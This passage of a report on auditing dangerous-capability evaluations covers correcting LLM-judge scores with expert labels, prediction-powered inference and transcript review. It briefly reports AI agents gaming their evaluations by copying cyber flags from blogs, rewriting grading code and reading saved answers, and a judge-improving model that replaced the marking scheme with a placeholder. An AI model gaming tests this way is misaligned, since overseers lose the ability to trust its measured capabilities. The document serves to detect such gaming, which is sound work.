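This reply works only if the second test produces a clear result in time. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but found the results ambiguous and already overtaken by newer models. A developer therefore has to decide in advance what to do while it waits for the expensive second test, and what to do if the result is inconclusive.

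Developers still argue from failure, but about more advanced capabilities. Anthropic already treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic training produce known chemical or biological (CB) weapons. It argued only that the model couldn't replace the rare expertise needed to develop new ones. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that this is probably right, but finds the evidence thin. The human assessments may have involved fewer than ten experts. The reviewers estimate that human participants had two to ten times the model's resources on one automated task, so the model's score may understate its ability. They also found no sign that Anthropic had asked outsiders to check the conclusion.

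### Which mistake costs more?

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, L the harm that extra safeguards would prevent if it is, and C the cost of those safeguards if it isn't. The safeguards are worth having when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or:

p > C / (C + L)

If L is 50 times C, the safeguards are worthwhile whenever p is above about 2%. In the earlier example, after 500 trials without a pass, an evaluator who started at a 50% chance of danger ended at 1%, and one who started at 90% ended at 9%. Only the first could justify releasing the model without extra safeguards.

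Barnett and Thiergart take a stricter view in *Declare and Justify*. They want evaluation-based regulation to stop development if tests reveal unacceptable danger or if a developer can't adequately justify its assumptions. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is sensible if a mistake could be catastrophic. But they believe nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, so their rule could stop development whatever the test results.

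The opposing argument is that false alarms also do harm. Safeguards can block legitimate researchers and delay useful products, and investigating a false alarm takes up scarce expert time. Inflated success rates like those in the coin-flip audit could also damage an evaluator's credibility, so that people ignore a later, correct warning. Anthropic found that even honestly reported uncertainty can make it harder to persuade others. It could justify its own precautions, but its evidence made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

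The right threshold also depends on which decisions a developer can reverse. If a better test shows that safeguards on a hosted model were unnecessary, the developer can relax them. But as Goemans and colleagues point out, nobody can effectively withdraw a model once people have copied it, so a mistaken belief that a model is safe does the most harm when its developer publishes the weights.

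## How can a few expert or laboratory checks correct a cheap score?

Having experts grade all 7,500 outcomes in the earlier search example was too expensive. But a decision about safeguards depends on only a few configurations, and fewer than a hundred expert verdicts can give a useful estimate of how often a given configuration succeeds. Evaluators can therefore use a cheap score to guide the search, and reserve expert or laboratory checks for auditing what the search finds.

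### A search followed by an audit

The audit has five steps:

1. Run the search on the proxy score and keep a record of every trial.
2. Choose a few candidates and freeze them, so that nobody changes the model, prompt, tools, scaffold or budget afterwards. Include at least one that scored lower but uses a different method, in case the judge wrongly rejects that method.
3. Run each candidate on fresh tasks and let the judge grade the results.
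4. Draw a random sample of the trials that the judge passed and another of the trials that it failed. Experts grade both samples without seeing the judge's verdicts.
5. Use the experts' verdicts to calculate a corrected success rate, and report it with an interval.

Suppose a frozen candidate makes 1,000 attempts and the judge passes 200. Experts check 30 of the 200 at random and confirm nine. The judge's estimated precision is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 48%. That implies about 60 real successes among the 200, with a range of roughly 33 to 96, and lowers the candidate's estimated success rate from 20% to 6%.

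Any successes among the 800 attempts that the judge marked as failures could raise this figure again. If experts check 30 of these attempts and find no successes, the success rate in this group could still be up to 11%, or 91 missed successes. Combining the two uncertainties gives an interval of about 3% to 16% for the overall success rate.

Most of the uncertainty at the upper end comes from the cases the judge marked as failures, because there are four times as many of them as cases it marked as successes. If experts checked 120 marked failures and found no successes, the upper end would fall to about 10%. An evaluator who worries about missing a dangerous capability should therefore consider having experts check more marked failures than marked successes.

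*A Coin Flip for Safety* saved work by labeling none of the answers the judge had marked as failures, so it couldn't estimate how many harmful answers the judge had missed. A compromise is to divide those answers into obvious refusals and serious attempts, label a sample drawn mostly from the serious attempts, and weight each group's result by the group's size.

If each verdict takes an hour, grading 30 successes and 30 failures would cost between $2,400 and $30,000 at the hourly rates used earlier. That is at most 1% of the cost of grading the whole search.

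### Why not check the highest scores?

Evaluators could send experts the 30 trials that the judge scored highest. If the judge has any skill, this is a quick way to find a real success. If the experts confirm 21 of the 30, for example, they have shown that the system can do the task.

But it doesn't show how often the system succeeds. Applying that 70% to all 200 positives would give 140 real successes, more than twice the estimate from the random sample. The estimate can also be too low, because the highest scores may come from the judge's largest mistakes. OpenAI's scientists retested the eight best of 44 DNA-assembly reactions, which made sense because they were choosing a method, but the retest could not show what share of all 44 beat the standard reaction.

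### Correcting the judge's pass rate

One way to combine many cheap verdicts with a few gold labels is to estimate the judge's error rates and then reverse their effect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

corrected rate = (judge's pass rate − false-positive rate) / J

J, defined earlier, is 1 minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. In one of their examples, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If this judge passes 30% of a system's answers, the corrected success rate is zero, because it would pass just as many if every answer were wrong. Narrowing the interval to less than ten percentage points would take about 200 labels, half for right answers and half for wrong ones.

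The judge's false-negative rate is hard to measure when successes are rare, because experts must first find enough real ones. They can't use only the successes they confirmed among the judge's positives, because that sample includes none that the judge missed.

Evaluators who reuse one configuration's error rates for another can get the wrong success rate. Suppose a judge passes 90% of configuration A's successes and 10% of its failures. Configuration B's answers sound more confident, so the judge passes 90% of its successes but 25% of its failures. Both configurations really succeed 10% of the time. The judge passes 18% of A's answers, which the formula corrects to 10%. It passes 31.5% of B's answers, and applying the formula with A's error rates gives B a success rate of 27%.

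Fiedler (2026) reports a real case of this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On a set of biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for a Gemma model's answers and 0.38 for a Qwen model's. Reusing error rates on these questions produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Dividing by a small J also magnifies any mistake in the error rates. The experts therefore need to label some answers from each frozen candidate.

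### Prediction-powered inference

A second method corrects the estimate directly, without separate error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Experts label a random sample of trials, and the evaluator measures how far the judge's average on that sample is from theirs. The evaluator then removes the same error from the judge's average on the remaining trials. A later refinement, PPI++, adds a weight λ for how much to rely on the judge:

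estimate = experts' rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge.

Suppose experts label 100 of the 1,000 attempts, drawn at random regardless of the judge's verdict. The judge passed 22 of these 100. The experts confirm eight of the 22 and find two successes among the other 78. The judge also passed 178 of the 900 attempts that the experts did not label.

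| Method | Estimated success rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 20% | Misleading, because it ignores the judge's bias |
| Experts' 100 labels alone | 10% | ±6 points |
| Original method (λ = 1) | 8% | ±8 points |
| Weighted method (λ about 0.3) | 9% | ±5 points |

The original method does worse here than using the expert labels alone, because the judge makes so many errors that correcting for them adds more noise than its extra verdicts remove. The weighted method does slightly better than the expert labels alone.

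The weight has to be estimated from the data, which is hard with few labels. The software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) requires at least 15 human labels before it reports any statistics for a judge. The method assumes that the labeled and unlabeled trials come from the same source, and that nobody used the labels to build the judge.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that prediction-powered inference had less bias and more efficient intervals than the error-rate formula. Lee and colleagues reply that their formula still works when the share of successes differs between the labeled answers and the answers being graded, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. In an audit of a frozen candidate, the labeled answers are a random sample of the candidate's own trials, so this advantage matters little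 and prediction-powered inference is usually the better choice.

Other versions of the method can make better use of the experts' time. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) lists some that divide the trials into groups, send experts more of the cases the judge is unsure about, or let the evaluator check results as the labels arrive.

### How many expert labels can a judge save?

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that for pass-or-fail verdicts on a random sample, no unbiased method can make each gold label worth more than this many labels:

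maximum gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the example above, ρ is about 0.47, so even unlimited judge verdicts could make 100 expert labels only as informative as about 128 labels without the verdicts.

They also prove that if the judge agrees with the gold labels no more often than the tested system succeeds, ρ² is at most one half, so using the judge can at most halve the number of gold labels needed. This condition usually holds when the tested model is better than the judge and the tasks are about as hard to judge as to do.

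The theorem covers systems that succeed at least half the time, but dangerous tasks often have low success rates. Swapping "success" and "failure" changes neither the correlation nor the agreement rate, so the same limit applies when the judge agrees with experts no more often than the system *fails*. If a system fails 99% of the time, a judge has to agree with experts more than 99% of the time to save over half of the expert labels.

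A judge can agree with experts on most attempts without reducing the number of expert checks needed. If 1% of attempts succeed and the judge passes a random 1%, it agrees with the experts about 98% of the time, and its pass rate matches the true success rate on average, but its verdicts don't indicate which attempts succeeded.

In tests on a multiple-choice benchmark and a chatbot benchmark, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible gain stayed below a factor of two, often well below, except when strong models judged a much weaker one. The models tested are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on their age. A judge can do better when a task is much easier to check than to perform, so a good expert checklist could save more labels than a stronger judge without one.

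### Cascades and repeated successes

Evaluators can also vary how carefully they test configurations during the search. Gideoni and colleagues recommend an evaluation cascade, in which every configuration gets a short, noisy test and only the best fifth get a longer one. If the short test makes three attempts per question and the long one makes ten, each configuration needs an average of 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 5 attempts per question. This is half as many as giving every configuration the long test, which is consistent with the reduction they estimate.

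For tasks that only experts can grade, a cascade could start with a cheap judge, continue with a stronger judge and a checklist, and end with the experts. But a good candidate that the first judge rejects will never reach the experts. Promoting a few randomly chosen low-scoring candidates would show how often this happens.

Gideoni and colleagues choose among the finalists by estimating the chance that one run of a scaffold would beat one run of each rival. They imagine one scaffold that always scores 20% and another that scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% otherwise. Their rule picks the first, although the second has a slightly higher average. This is sensible for a product that must be dependable, but an evaluator looking for the worst a system can do should worry more about the second scaffold.

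*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers to a request before counting it as a success. A judge often makes the same mistake about similar answers, so having an expert read two or three answers that differ from one another is probably more useful.

### Reading the transcripts

An expert who sees only the final answer may not notice that the system copied it, or that a broken tool made the task impossible. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of both kinds of error. Some systems found the flags for cyber tasks in online blogs, and others rewrote the code that graded them. Other errors made systems look less capable than they were. Evaluators have recorded refusals as failures, and adding missing tools often improved performance by more than 10%.

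Kirgis and colleagues tested their approach on τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 customer service tasks. They looked for tasks that almost every model failed and that stronger models failed relatively more often. Language models then read the instructions, the record of each run, the submitted answer and the official solution, and judged whether the grade was right. People then checked the results and found that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine official solutions conflicted with the airline's policy, eight tasks had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

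Across 13 models, the average share of tasks that a model solved five times out of five was 20.8% with the faulty tasks included and 40.0% without them. Removing any 25 tasks that the models almost never solved would have roughly doubled the score, so the evidence that the removed tasks were faulty comes from the human check rather than the increase.

Kirgis and colleagues advise deciding first what the reading is for, which is especially useful in a dangerous-capability audit. If the aim is to find rare events such as cheating, people can check every suspected case, so the automated reader should flag anything doubtful. If the aim is to estimate how often something happens, false alarms matter as much as misses, and people have to check the reader's labels on transcripts not used to write its instructions.

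One objection is that this only replaces one unreliable judge with another. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a particular behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out a long task. This reply is convincing for questions such as whether a system opened a file containing the answers, but less so for whether a laboratory plan would work, because the transcript may not contain the evidence. Transcripts can still help evaluators choose which failed trials to send to an expert.

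### Checks that a judge can't overrule

Another way to improve an LLM judge's scores is to rewrite its instructions until the scores match the experts'. Wahi (2026) tried this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*. The judge rated the quality of 54 collections of code from 1 to 5, and Wahi compared its ratings with reference ratings over six rounds.

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
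|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original instructions | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions to reduce leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for one kind of memory fault | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for another kind of fault | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation required before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

The only clear improvement came from making the judge write its reasons before its score, with the marking scheme unchanged. Wahi's explanation is that a model can fail to follow advice about what to value, but a format that puts the reasons first prevents it from giving the score before them.

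The evidence is limited. The last round matched only three more ratings than the first, Wahi ran each version once, and all the models came from one family. Only 15 of the 54 reference ratings came from people, and a model tuned to those people's ratings supplied the rest.

The case for mechanical checks is stronger because it rests on failures that can be seen without precise measurement. In an early version of the system, a model meant to improve the judge replaced the whole marking scheme with a placeholder. The software then couldn't read the judge's output, so it recorded a default score of 3 every time. That score happened to be closer to the human average, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the broken judge.

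Wahi's later system checks every proposed change with fixed rules before a language model reviews it. The rules limit the number of edits, flag instructions to read files or run commands, and test whether the output still has the right format. The system rejects any change that breaks a rule, regardless of the model's review. Even when the model approves a change, the system reruns the tests and reverses the change if it lowers the score. This happened six times in about 50 rounds, including once when a change approved by the model had cut the pass rate from 89% to 33%.

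Wahi also recommends including a task that no honest system can pass. On a set of 47 contract tasks, some systems scored 100% by reading saved answers, and they were caught because one task was accidentally impossible. Without access to the saved answers, the score was 68%. In a cyber test, evaluators could include a target with no weakness and no flag.

Fixed rules catch only the problems that somebody thought of, and a rule that is too strict could reject a real success. The safest rules to enforce automatically check whether a trial was valid, such as whether the grader could read the output. Evaluators should treat an unreadable output as a missing result and investigate it rather than assign a default score.

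### What happens when the search uses the gold labels?

Evaluators could have experts grade a few of the leading answers after each round of the search, add the judge's mistakes to its instructions as examples, and continue with the corrected judge. This should make it harder for the search to keep exploiting one error, such as a preference for confident answers.

But those labels can no longer measure how good the judge is. Wahi tuned one judge on the 15 examples with human ratings until it agreed with 80% of them. It agreed with 52% of the ratings across all 54 examples, which implies about 41% on the other 39. Some of that drop may come from the model-written reference ratings, but a judge tuned on so few examples would probably do worse on new ones anyway.

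An audit set can lose its value even if nobody shows it to the judge. Suppose evaluators write 20 versions of a judge, each with a true accuracy of 60%, and test them all on the same 50 expert-graded answers. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 73% by luck. Evaluators who keep that version and report its score have run a second search, this time for a judge that scores well on the audit set.

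Wahi's system keeps some test cases hidden from the models that propose changes and reveals only the overall score on them. In the largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on 81 visible cases and by 10.5 on 19 hidden ones. The rise on the hidden cases amounts to only two cases, though Wahi considers the result good evidence of a real improvement. Even an overall score reveals a little about the hidden cases each time it is reported, so a search that keeps whatever raises the score will gradually fit those cases too.

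The simplest protection is to divide the expert labels by purpose. One set can go into the judge's instructions, a second can help choose between versions of the judge, and a third is withheld until the candidates are frozen. If labels are too scarce for that, evaluators can divide them into five parts, tune a judge on four, measure its errors on the fifth, and repeat until every part has served as the test. This makes better use of the labels for correcting a judge, but it doesn't protect against a search that has already used them to choose its configurations. Evaluators still need new labels from the frozen candidates' own trials to measure the final success rate, and if they change a candidate after seeing the result, they need another set for the new version.
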